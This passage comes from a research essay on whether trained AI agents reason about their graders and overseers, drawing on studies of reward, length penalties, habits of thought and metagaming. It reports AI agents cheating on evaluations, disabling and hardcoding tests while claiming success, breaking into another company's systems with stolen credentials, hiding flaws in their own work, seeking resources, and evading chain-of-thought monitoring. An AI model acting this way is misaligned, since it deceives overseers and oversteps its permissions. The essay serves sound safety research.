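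The calculation changes for long tasks because more is at risk. Suppose a task has the length and value of 100 of these episodes, and occasions when such thinking is useful arise at the same rate. The chance of at least one is about 9.5 per cent. Constant thinking uses up 2 per cent of the task's value, or two episodes' worth, so a useful answer has to be worth about 21 episodes, much as before. But an overseer who stops this task can destroy up to 100 episodes' worth of work, so an agent with no goals beyond the task could find it worthwhile to think about its overseer throughout.

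The threshold also falls with the price of computation. If the price falls to a tenth, the payoff needed for constant thinking falls from 20 episodes to 2, and for cue-triggered thinking from 0.2 to 0.02. Cheaper computation lowers the threshold less if the agent has a deadline, because each thought still takes time away from the task.

### What length penalties remove

All these figures assume that longer thinking is penalized, which is often not true of language models. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) points out that longer chains of thought are more likely to contain the right steps, so a common form of reinforcement learning keeps reinforcing length. The resulting models take many shallow steps and switch often between thoughts. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tests models on questions that lack information needed for an answer. An ideal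 planner would notice the gap and stop, but reasoning models keep thinking, and the paper suggests that weak length limits in training are the main cause. Another model picked up the pattern after training on just 50 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It wrote much longer answers, even to questions that had all the needed information, and declined fewer of the unanswerable ones.

The most direct remedy is a length penalty. In the simple version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct response of *L* tokens earns

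R = 1 − γL

where γ is a small number. Suppose that γ is 0.0001 and that a model writes 1,000 tokens and is right half the time, for an average reward of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A 20-token aside about who will check the work reduces the reward for a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.898. To pay for itself, the aside has to raise the chance of a correct answer by about 0.11 percentage points. A useless aside therefore does lower the average reward, but by so little that it could easily survive in a training process with slack.

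Developers also penalise length in other ways. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2025), the training of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 penalised the longer responses in each group of attempts at the same question. ThinkPrune instead cuts off responses at a maximum length, which it lowers in stages. A response that is cut off usually has no answer and so earns no reward. Models learned to write less with minimal loss of performance, so they can't have needed much of what they wrote before. With a fixed maximum, however, an aside doesn't reduce the reward as long as the model still finishes within the limit.

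Raising the penalty enough to eliminate every idle thought would harm performance too much. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes a point beyond which the penalty dominates and accuracy gradually declines, and *PACE* (2026) warns that length penalties often shorten responses at the expense of performance. Researchers have therefore developed milder penalties. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, includes one that is more lenient with longer responses, to leave room for the reasoning that difficult questions need. This makes sense for mathematics, but it penalizes stray thoughts less on long, difficult tasks, where the agent may also have most to lose if an overseer steps in.

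An ordinary length penalty counts tokens regardless of their content. It most discourages text that adds little to the reward, so it may discourage a third check of some arithmetic more than a good guess about the grader. Some methods also depend on content. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes one that rewards a model for leaving out invalid parts of its reasoning, and proposes training a separate model to score how concise the reasoning is. A scorer that rated remarks about overseers as unnecessary could discourage them far more than a length penalty would.

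Shorter text may also mean only that the model writes down less of its thinking. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of shortening the chain of thought in three reasoning models. It finds that shortening does not always make the text less faithful to the model's reasoning or less useful to someone monitoring the model. It also discusses two earlier studies. In one, a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, although the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, probably because Chinese has no spaces between words. In the other, a length penalty made monitoring harder in toy tasks. An agent that stops mentioning its overseers after such training may therefore still be thinking about them. Carlsmith's ten steps of reasoning would fit inside the computation for a single token,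 which a length penalty does not affect.

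## The case that trained models repeat the thoughts that training rewarded

The argument from usefulness and the argument from cost both describe an agent that has a thought because it expects to gain from it. They disagree about how often thoughts about overseers and resources are worth having, but in both, the agent would drop such a thought once it stopped being worth having. A trained language model may instead keep having thoughts that came before high scores in training, even where they now gain it nothing. To predict what the model will think about, we would then need to know which thoughts were rewarded in training, and these may be quite different from the thoughts that would benefit it now.

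### How a thought gets credit for a score

Reasoning models usually learn through policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts how likely the model is to write each token. In a common version, the algorithm compares the score of each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, R̄ is the average score of the group, and Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage. Some versions also divide by how widely the scores vary. The algorithm adjusts the network to make every token in the attempt more likely in its context if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The tokens in the chain of thought get the same credit as those in the answer, even if the grader scored only the answer.

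Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and the grader gives 1 to code that passes hidden tests and 0 to code that fails. In four attempts, the model remarks in its chain of thought that there may be hidden tests, and three of these pass. In the other four it doesn't mention tests, and one passes. The average score is therefore 0.5. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is 0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure. The remark receives a credit of 0.5 three times and −0.5 once, an average of 0.25, so the model becomes more likely to make it.

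The model never estimated what the remark was worth. The gap of 0.5 between the two groups is a rough estimate of that, but it exists only in the scores and describes past attempts at one task. The network keeps only a greater tendency to write such remarks in similar contexts. If a user later asks for a short script that nobody will test, the model may write the remark anyway, though it is useless there. Nobody scores that script either, so the model doesn't become less likely to write the remark again.

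Training can also credit a thought that didn't help. If the remark made no difference and every attempt had an even chance of passing, the attempts containing it would still come out at least this far ahead about one time in seven. Such luck tends to cancel out over many groups of attempts, so training mostly strengthens thoughts that helped, at least on the training tasks.

How fast a thought spreads depends on how common it already is. If the model makes the remark with probability *p*, and making it raises the average score by *d*, the average push on its tendency to make the remark is proportional to

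p(1 − p)d

When *d* is 0.5, this comes to 0.125 if the model makes the remark half the time, but only about 0.005 if it makes the remark once in a hundred attempts. Training can hardly strengthen a thought that the model almost never has, so which thoughts it strengthens depends heavily on what the model learned earlier from human writing. Training is equally slow to remove a harmful thought that has become rare.

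### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, stated this view before reasoning models existed. Turner argued that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and objected to the habit of describing reward as what a trained agent is trying to get. If developers reward an agent for picking up trash, the reward strengthens the agent's routines for recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away, but the agent need not come to want the reward.

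The same account applies to thoughts. If developers reward a model for passing tests, it may develop a habit of noticing signs of a test and guessing what the test checks, without caring about the score. Training would have reinforced this habit of thought, which would appear whether or not it was still useful.

Some critics reply that this describes simple learning systems better than it describes people or language models, which can form an idea of reward and aim for it. An early reply to Turner described how this might happen in an agent that receives its reward as an input. If training has made the agent curious, it may wonder what this input is, notice that it varies with the agent's behaviour, and try to raise it. Language models do not usually receive their training scores as input, but their training data includes a great deal about how developers score models.

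Turner's account of how reward works allows for a model that behaves as though reward were its goal. Training could produce a routine for working out what a grader would reward in any situation, in the same way that it produces any other routine. So we also need to know how flexible the learned routines are.

### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

In 2026 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, proposed testing how flexibly a behaviour responds to new evidence. A reflex stays the same whatever the context shows, while a model that pursues reward flexibly changes its methods to suit the situation, which usually takes some reasoning.

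Suppose that every sandbox (an isolated computer for a model to work in) had the same simple flaw during training, and exploiting it always raised the score. A model with a reflex might start every later session with the command that used to work, even on a user's machine, where it fails because it refers to a folder that doesn't exist. The model might try the command again an hour later, and give a different bad explanation each time the user asks why. A model pursuing a higher score would instead notice the failure and look for another way out.

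A real example is the style of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It has verbal habits that annoy many readers, and nostalgebraist suspects that they come from AI judges that were easy to please during training. If a user tells the model that one of these tricks doesn't work on them, it will agree, explain accurately why, and then do it again. It would stop if it were trying to please the user, or even a judge of user satisfaction, because any such judge could see that the user was annoyed.

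According to nostalgebraist, nearly all the unwanted effects of reinforcement learning seen in ordinary use are reflexes. nostalgebraist programs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, almost daily and has not seen it cheat. Many of these sessions are discussions of software design with no hidden answer to find, and the model doesn't search for one. However, it sometimes fails to mention flaws in its own work that it has probably detected, and it spends too much effort on small errors that are easy to check while neglecting larger matters that are not.

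Yet the same model tries very hard to get high scores in tests. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR, which measures what AI agents can do, could not give it a meaningful score on its main measure. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A fixed routine could not have done this, because the agents had to respond to whatever they found.

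### What switches the pursuit on

The explanation nostalgebraist offers is that models can recognise a graded episode, meaning a task that has a definite end and is then scored, like a school exam. Someone who once studied how exams award marks doesn't look for a hidden marking scheme in a request from their manager, but would look for one again if they sat another exam. Similarly, a model could keep the whole approach it learned in training and use it only when a task looks like training.

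An informal comparison by nostalgebraist supports this. When Claude saw the scores an AI judge gave its solutions, it became fixated on raising them, in ways that missed the purpose of the task. When Claude instead saw the judge's criteria, presented as a description of what was wanted, its solutions were much closer to that purpose. The criteria were the same, so the visible score seems to have made the difference. But nostalgebraist had not studied this systematically, and even an agent that only wanted to help could reasonably conclude that a user who keeps reporting a number cares about it.

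If nostalgebraist is right, a habit can trigger flexible thinking. Because of its training, the model might treat every exam-like task as an exam, and then reason carefully about the particular grader. It would think about graders in exam-like tasks that nobody will grade, but not in ordinary-looking work that someone is secretly grading.

One commenter objects that conversations are graded episodes too, since developers also use AI judges to train a model's manner in conversation. If a graded episode is enough to set off all-out pursuit, models should have learned to attack those judges, for example by writing text that tricks them into giving full marks. Nobody seems to have reported this. Either simple tricks already score so high that there is little left to gain, or the models cannot fool the judges completely, or something else sets off the pursuit.

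Other commenters have suggested what that might be. One thinks the important difference is between short sessions with frequent check-ins and long runs without a person present. This commenter has told coding agents to keep working until several hundred tests passed, and returned hours later to a report of success, but the agent had disabled 15 of the tests as impossible and written the expected answers for 10 others directly into the program. Another commenter thinks cheating is a last resort, and described a model that seemed desperate to succeed by any means after failing for hours to repair an old hard drive.

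These explanations are hard to separate in everyday use because long runs tend to be difficult and often have a score as well. An experiment could separate them by removing the score from long runs. Cheating should fall if the resemblance to an exam is responsible, but change little if the length of the run is.

### Schoen's objections

Schoen, who co-wrote a 2026 study of how models reason about graders and overseers, replied to nostalgebraist. One of Schoen's objections is that the reflex view describes newer models less well than older ones. Schoen cites experiments that change what a model believes about its grader, and argues that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants.

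Another objection is that nostalgebraist relies too heavily on personal experience. Other people find that models regularly cheat in everyday programming. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, finds that cheating becomes more likely as AI agents put more work into a task. But Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone on very difficult projects, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical tasks to see less cheating.

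Schoen also finds GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior less puzzling than nostalgebraist does. It seems remarkable to nostalgebraist that the model is so good at discussing software design, since no automatic test can check a design's quality, and that it doesn't pursue a score while doing so. Schoen replies that companies commonly have one model grade another's work against criteria that a model wrote, so training may have covered design work directly. Another commenter adds that such criteria are harder to guess and exploit than a set of tests, so doing what the user wants may have been the easiest way to score well.

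If trained models repeat the thoughts that training rewarded, that would explain the good behaviour without a switch from an exam mode to a working mode. The good behaviour would then be a product of reward, but the model could be either repeating a habit or still trying to satisfy an imagined grader. The two would look the same until the model met a user who wanted something other than what graders usually reward. Fable kept its verbal habits with such users.

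In the exchange that followed, nostalgebraist accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and that other users may often see cheating, but maintained that this depends on the context. Schoen answered that this claim was far weaker than the impression the original post gave. They now mostly agree that flexible pursuit exists, but still disagree about how much of a model's ordinary work it explains, and neither side can settle that from personal experience.

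### Whether many reflexes add up to pursuit

A more basic objection is that reflexes and pursuing goals differ only in degree. One commenter compares a language model to an animal brain, which is also made of simple parts that respond to particular signals. As developers train a model on more varied tasks, its reflexes come to depend on more features of the situation, including conclusions from its own earlier reasoning. With enough such reflexes, the model could do whatever raises its score in almost any situation, and calling its behaviour reflexive would tell us very little.

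For example, suppose the best way to handle a grader depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tests are visible and whether a person will read the code. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways. If training covered 200 of the combinations and the model handles only those well, it has learned 200 reflexes. If it also handles the other 824 well, it has learned something about how the facts matter. Most models will probably be somewhere in between, so the useful question is how well a model's thinking fits new situations.

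This makes a trained model more like an ideal planner, but they still differ. An ideal planner drops a question as soon as it sees that the answer would be useless, whereas a model with very many reflexes drops it only if one of them responds to whatever made the answer useless.

### Why habits might give way to reflection

Even if today's models act largely out of habit, later ones might not. In 2025 Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, described how a language-model agent could begin to reason unprompted about its own goals. Herd imagines a successor to Claude that works on long tasks, corrects some of its own mistakes and has a limited long-term memory. It starts out as helpful and ethical as its developers intended.

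The argument begins with ordinary planning. An agent asked to evaluate a product might divide the work into parts, such as sorting real reviews from fake ones. After finishing a part, it has to recall that it did this to judge the product, and that it is judging the product because the user asked. Normally the agent then hands over its results. But it could go one step further and ask why it does what users ask. Developers train agents to move up and down such a chain of aims, and Herd sees no sharp line that would stop them at the user's request.

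Herd then argues that an agent has a reason to take that step. It can gain from understanding its goal better, because an agent that misunderstands its goal may work towards the wrong thing. Replacing the goal wouldn't help, since an agent that wants to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to want something else. Herd expects misunderstanding to be a real problem for language models, whose goals exist only as tendencies spread across the network. The model can't look them up, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

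The third step is that the agent's reasoning may not lead to sensible conclusions, even if the agent behaved well in training. To work out what a goal implies, the agent may imagine cases that training did not cover, such as being in charge of its own situation. It might conclude that it should be helpful in just the way its makers intended, or that it has only ever followed suggestions in its input and could supply those suggestions itself.

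Without memory, an odd thought about goals disappears at the end of the task, but an agent that can store its conclusions needs to reach each one only once.

Herd also explains why training might not prevent this. An agent that abandons its task gets a low score, so training discourages thoughts that stray from the task. But this effect weakens as such thoughts become rare, as in the formula above, where the push on a thought nearly vanishes once *p* is close to zero. Training therefore suppresses them only about as much as the training tasks require, and the suppression may not hold if a later situation prompts them more strongly. Training also rewards very similar thinking, such as careful reasoning about subgoals and about what users mean.

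Herd compares the change to the shift from habitual to deliberate thought that psychologists describe in people. A model now adopts a user's goal by habit. If it began to deliberate about the goal, its past behaviour would be a poor guide to what it did next.

The weakest step in Herd's argument is the one from the user's request to the question behind it. In terms of the value of computation, considering that question has no value if the agent would deliver the same results whatever it concluded, as would normally be the case for an agent with one report to finish. An agent that sets its own priorities for months, and has to decide what its instructions imply in cases its users never considered, would gain more from considering it. The argument therefore fits agents with long, loosely defined responsibilities better than the ones most people use.

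There was also little direct evidence. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments on what happens when models reason about their goals. He did try to lead Claude Opus 4.1 through the argument in one long conversation. The model could produce many of the steps itself but needed considerable prodding to go very deep. This suggests that it was capable of such thoughts, but is not evidence that it would have them unprompted.

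### How deep the training goes

One commenter replied to Herd that being able to reason about a goal doesn't mean being able to change it. People can ask why they get thirsty and decide they would rather not, but they still get thirsty. Similarly, a language model can't stop producing tokens, whatever it concludes about doing so. Following instructions is not built in to the same extent, but developers have used an enormous amount of computation to train models to do it. The commenter thinks this training may have shaped models to have particular thoughts more thoroughly than anything has shaped human brains to. A model might learn a distorted idea of following instructions, but it is hard to see how it could reason its way out of following them.

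Herd answered with the commenter's own example of hunger strikers. They still feel hunger, but they have adopted a goal that matters more to them, and some have died for it. An agent's stated goals can guide much of its behaviour even when they conflict with its deeper tendencies.

Neither of them denies that a capable model could think about its goals, and the commenter's point about thirst even assumes it. They dispute whether such thinking would change anything. If it wouldn't, an ideal planner would soon stop. A trained model might continue, because its thinking doesn't depend on calculating whether the thinking is useful. It could keep reflecting on its goals simply because people often reflect on theirs in the texts it learned from.

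### What forecasters expect

People who have tried to assign probabilities disagree in similar ways. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what goals a future system called Agent-3 would have. Agent-3 is a fully automated research engineer whose copies share memories. It can work for weeks without help, although nearly all its training was on much shorter tasks. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the chance that various types of goal would feature prominently in an accurate account of its behaviour. Several types can be prominent at once, so the figures can add up to more than 100 per cent.

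| What would feature prominently | Kokotajlo | The two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that people wrote down for it | 25% | 5% and 40% |
| Goals its developers intended | 15% | 30% and 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% and 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% and 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, or that help with most goals | 50% | 80% and 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% and 50% |
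| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% and 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% and 80% |

These are guesses by three people who call themselves extremely uncertain. One gives a probability that reward will be prominent ten times as high as another's, so the forecast gives little support for confidence that models will or won't seek reward. All three think it at least 80 per cent likely that models will have different goals in different circumstances. This fits nostalgebraist's later description of models that chase scores in exam-like tasks and behave quite differently elsewhere.

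The main argument for reward as a goal, as Kokotajlo gives it, is that a model trying to do anything else will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then correct it. But training may end before that happens if such occasions are rare, and they may never arise if what the model pursues predicted reward perfectly throughout training. In one experiment that Kokotajlo describes, a network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network moved past it toward the corner. The habit continued after it had stopped being useful, though the network was tiny and could not reason about where the cheese might be.

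Kokotajlo also suggests that an agent whose training included many video games might come to care about scores in general. If someone later added a score counter to its office software, the counter might distract the agent from its work, even if the agent knew that the number no longer affected its training. This resembles what nostalgebraist later described in Claude, although nostalgebraist was using the score to guide the task.

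### How a deliberate thought can become a habit

Herd expects reflection to displace habit, but Kokotajlo describes the opposite. During training, an agent might collect information, gather resources and flatter people because it has worked out that doing so helps it be helpful. But working this out every time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and keeps the behaviour, until the agent seeks resources with no further purpose in mind.

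This shows that habits can be harmful. In this story, pressure to think less removed only the explanation, because pursuing resources was still rewarded. The agent might keep asking how to get more computing power, with no reason given in its chain of thought, even in situations where an ideal planner would see no use for it.

Training can also create a habit of not thinking about something. Suppose an agent has instructions to serve humanity's interests but spends most of its time on its company's research. Considering whether the research serves humanity would take time from the task, and if the agent decided that it didn't, it might stop working and score nothing. Kokotajlo therefore expects training to favour agents that accept the company's view on this question. He compares them to an employee who avoids office politics because raising such questions has been unpleasant in the past.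 Such an agent might not think about its overseers even when doing so would help it, so the absence of these thoughts would not show that it had considered them and found them useless.

### When the usefulness changes

An ideal planner and a model with a habit of thought can behave identically while training conditions last. They differ when a task only looks like one where thinking about the grader would help, or when thinking about the grader would help but the task doesn't look that way.

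| Situation | Ideal planner | Model with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test, and a grader will score it | Thinks about the grader if the answer would help | Thinks about the grader |
| Looks like a test, but the agent has good evidence that nobody will score it | Stops thinking about the grader | Goes on thinking about the grader |
| Looks like ordinary work, and nobody will score it | Doesn't think about a grader | Doesn't think about a grader |
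| Looks like ordinary work, but a file shows that someone will score it in an unusual way | Starts thinking about the grader | Probably doesn't think about the grader |

The second and fourth situations are the informative ones. Suppose a model mentions hidden tests in 60 of 100 attempts at a programming task, and is then told that there are none. If it still mentions them about 60 times, the remark is a habit, unless the model doesn't believe what it was told. If the number falls to almost zero, the model may have judged the thought useless, or it may have learned in training to drop the subject whenever it is told something like this. The fourth situation is less open to these doubts if training never included the scoring method, because the model would have to work out for itself that the grader was worth thinking about.

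If long work, memory and reflection weaken habits, as Herd forecasts, the same model should behave more like the planner late in a long project than at the start, especially if it has lasting memory. If training has fixed the habits deeply enough, the model should behave much the same in the hundredth hour as in the first.

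## How well trained models choose what to think about

The argument that an agent will think about its overseers when doing so is useful applies to a trained model only to the extent that what the model thinks about depends on how useful the thinking is.

### Why every agent has to approximate

No practical agent can always pick the best computation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. The company receives the day's orders at midnight and needs routes for each fleet by 5am. It has default routes that a program can improve, and it knows exactly how much any amount of computing time would save in each city. In five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With a 6am deadline, it could save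 4 units by spending all six hours on the third city. The extra hour changes the entire plan, so a company that always worked on whichever city the next hour of computing would improve most could easily spend the night on the wrong cities.

Anyone can compare the possible plans for three cities, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from problems that need some initial work before they yield any benefit. If each extra hour on a problem always gained less than the hour before, dividing the time would be easy. Thinking about an overseer may well need such initial work, since a partial understanding of what the overseer permits could be useless.

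The second example is a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three and the others take two each. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because only gold would be better, and otherwise it should test for copper. The best next test therefore depends on the result of the last one. Finding the best first step in such problems is NP-hard (at least as difficult as the newspaper problem), even when one simple test per option reveals its value.

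These proofs concern the worst cases, and an agent may do well on the cases it usually meets. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do. The experiments concern two separate abilities, choosing how long to think and choosing which subject to think about. A student could stop at the right moment on every exam question and still do badly because they answered the questions in printed order. Most of the measurements cover how long models think.

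### Training a model to weigh length against usefulness

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a version of the value of computation into training. The reward for a chain of thought *z* is

R = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ·l(z)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the correct answer, π is the probability the model gives that answer, l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain, and γ is the penalty per token. If a chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, its usefulness is log 4, or about 1.4, before subtracting the length penalty.

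The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept those that scored above the question's average, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the method with STaR, an earlier one that rewards only correct answers. With the new reward, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 146 tokens per answer instead of 215, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

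A model could achieve this by writing less on every question. To test for that, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the original model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the new reward wrote 72 tokens on the easy questions and 145 on the hard ones, a difference of 50 per cent. With STaR the difference was 34 per cent. In the larger model it was 36 per cent with either method, so there the new reward shortened the chains without matching them any better to difficulty. A standard instruction-tuned version of the larger model wrote almost the same amount on both, with 226 tokens on easy questions and 228 on hard ones.

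These are small models from before reasoning models were common, and De Sabbata and colleagues did not test agents. Calculating the reward also requires the correct answer, so the model cannot do it while working for a user and can only learn to write chains like those that scored well. The reward applies to the whole chain and does not compare one subject with another. This training should discourage the model from remarking on who will check its answer to a school science question, but that tells us little about tasks where the checker matters.

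### Thinking too long and giving up too soon

Later reasoning models write far more, often when they shouldn't. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) measures both overthinking on simple questions and underthinking on hard ones. On multiple-choice questions, overthinking grew almost in proportion to the number of options, even though most of the added options were distractors. In some cases a model found the correct answer, kept thinking, and then abandoned it.

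Models may keep reasoning even when they have the information they need to stop. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a model's internal activity carries signals of whether its answer is correct, but that the model doesn't reliably use them to stop early. Agents can also keep reasoning when they should interact with their environment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes three such patterns found by Cuadron and colleagues.

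Abandoning a line of thought too soon is closer to choosing what to think about. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) counts a new thought each time the model changes its approach, often with a word such as "alternatively". One solution contained 25 thoughts, and models switched more often when their answers were wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites figures from early work on underthinking, in which wrong answers contained 225 per cent more tokens and 418 per cent more switches than correct ones, or about 37 per cent less text per switch. *SmartSwitch* (2025) finds that hasty switching, defined using a threshold of 100 tokens, becomes more frequent as problems get harder.

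It is hard to say how much of this is bad judgement, because difficult problems produce both wrong answers and dead ends, and an ideal planner would also leave a dead end quickly. *The Deterministic Horizon* mentions a study that found the opposite fault, in which DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to ways of framing a problem that it had already explored. A model that abandons promising approaches and revisits exhausted ones is not following the value of computation closely. But all these approaches were to the set task, so the studies don't show how often a model leaves the task to think about a subject of its own.

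Training can make models better at choosing how long to think. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters choose one of three modes with the first token of its response: answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. After training on mathematics problems, it used all three. Its brief answers were more accurate than its long ones because it used the brief modes for easier problems. On simpler arithmetic problems from another test, it used 76 per cent fewer tokens with no further training. So even a very small model can learn to judge difficulty before it starts. However, it chooses only how much effort to spend on a subject the user has already chosen.

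### Whether errors after long reasoning are consistent

An agent that steadily pursued some hidden aim should make errors that point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether errors do this or scatter. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, the part that is the same on every run, and variance, the part that changes. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias. If it picks a different wrong option on each run, much of its error is variance. Their measure is

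error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors were more scattered where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question at the median length. Errors were much more scattered in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. Asking for more reasoning slightly reduced the scatter for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself is unlikely to be the cause.

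In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to the word "incoherence", since a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent while making almost no errors. RobertM also disputes the paper's claims about larger models, which became more consistent on easy questions but showed a noisy trend the other way on the hardest. RobertM accepts that the result about length could have been reported honestly. In the comments, the researchers agreed that the term had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They defended the result about length as extremely robust.

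*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also challenges that result. A long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, whoever writes it, so differences between long and short runs may reflect the questions rather than the models. This objection is good for multiple-choice questions but fits the programming tasks less well, because there the researchers counted actions and scored the code by which tests it passed.

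The main limitation of Hägele and colleagues' study as evidence about how models choose subjects is that it measured answers, which can vary while the thoughts behind them stay the same. A model might wonder about its grader in all 30 runs and give 30 different answers. The researchers point out that consistent scheming would show up as bias, but this would happen only on tasks where the scheming changed the outcome. The same design could measure subjects directly if someone counted how many of the 30 chains of thought mentioned the overseer. An ideal planner starting from the same beliefs would begin with the same thought every time, unless two thoughts were equally valuable. If a model mentioned the overseer in half its runs, much of what it thought about would depend on chance.

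### Choosing which question to work on

The closest measurements of how models choose what to think about come from tests that give a model several problems and one budget for all of them. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each with its point value shown. The models could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them. The table gives average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

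| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work and printed position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Effort and printed position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of their token budget near the end. Point values made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues also gave each model the questions one at a time with a generous budget, to see which it could solve and how many tokens it needed. In exams of 10 questions, the models did no better than chance at choosing the questions with the most points per token. They spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even when given each one separately.

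When the hardest questions came first and earned the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to start at the top of the exam, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. In 20-question exams, telling five smaller models to plan raised the share of questions they did substantial work on from 40 to 54 per cent, but their effort followed the point values even less than it did without that instruction.

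In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems. Each model had a budget of either 20 or 80 per cent of what it would normally use. The researchers used the model's results on single problems to calculate the best way to divide the same budget. The model's own division did worse than this in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and access to tools, and equally well in the other. Without tools, the average loss was 1.16 correct answers out of six. No real agent could fully close this gap, because the calculation uses knowledge of which problems the model will solve. An equal split needs no such knowledge, and with the larger budget it still beat at least three of the six models. However, this comparison is generous to the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt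 at that problem on its own succeeded within its share of the budget.

Agents that could run commands and see their remaining budget usually came closer to the best way of dividing it. With 20 per cent of its normal budget, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the best division's score in mathematics, with 4.46 correct answers, but managed only 2.24 out of a possible 3.56 in programming. Opus 4.8 and three other models changed strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5 to 63.4 per cent of their runs. GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never did, by the researchers' strict criteria.

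Wang and colleagues partly made up for this by requiring three of the agents to try every problem once before returning to any. All three improved in programming, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro going from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10, but Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48 in abstract reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that a programmer can learn from a failed test where more work will help, whereas an agent learns very little from a quick look at an abstract puzzle.

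Training may also help. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to solve or skip problems under a shared limit, and *TRIAGE* (2026) tests whether a model can commit to a plan before it attempts anything. According to Fan and colleagues, the models in *ROI-Reasoning* still take the problems in a fixed order, so they don't learn which one to start with.

These experiments weaken the inference that a model will have a thought because the thought would be valuable. If printed point values barely affect a model's effort, its effort is unlikely to closely match the unstated value of understanding an overseer. But the exams cannot show that models don't think about overseers unprompted, because every subject in them was on the page. A model that thinks about whatever it is presented with might think about its overseer once the overseer refuses a command, but too little beforehand.

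## Whether models reason about graders and overseers without being asked

The most detailed evidence on whether models reason about graders and overseers that nobody mentioned comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They followed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, through part of its training and counted how often it reasoned about who would score or check its work.

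### What counts as metagaming

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the model's prompt. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Suppose a prompt casts the model as the operator of a water treatment plant whose manager reads the logs. The model is metagaming if it thinks that a program will score the whole conversation for honesty, but not if it thinks about the manager, who is part of the scenario.

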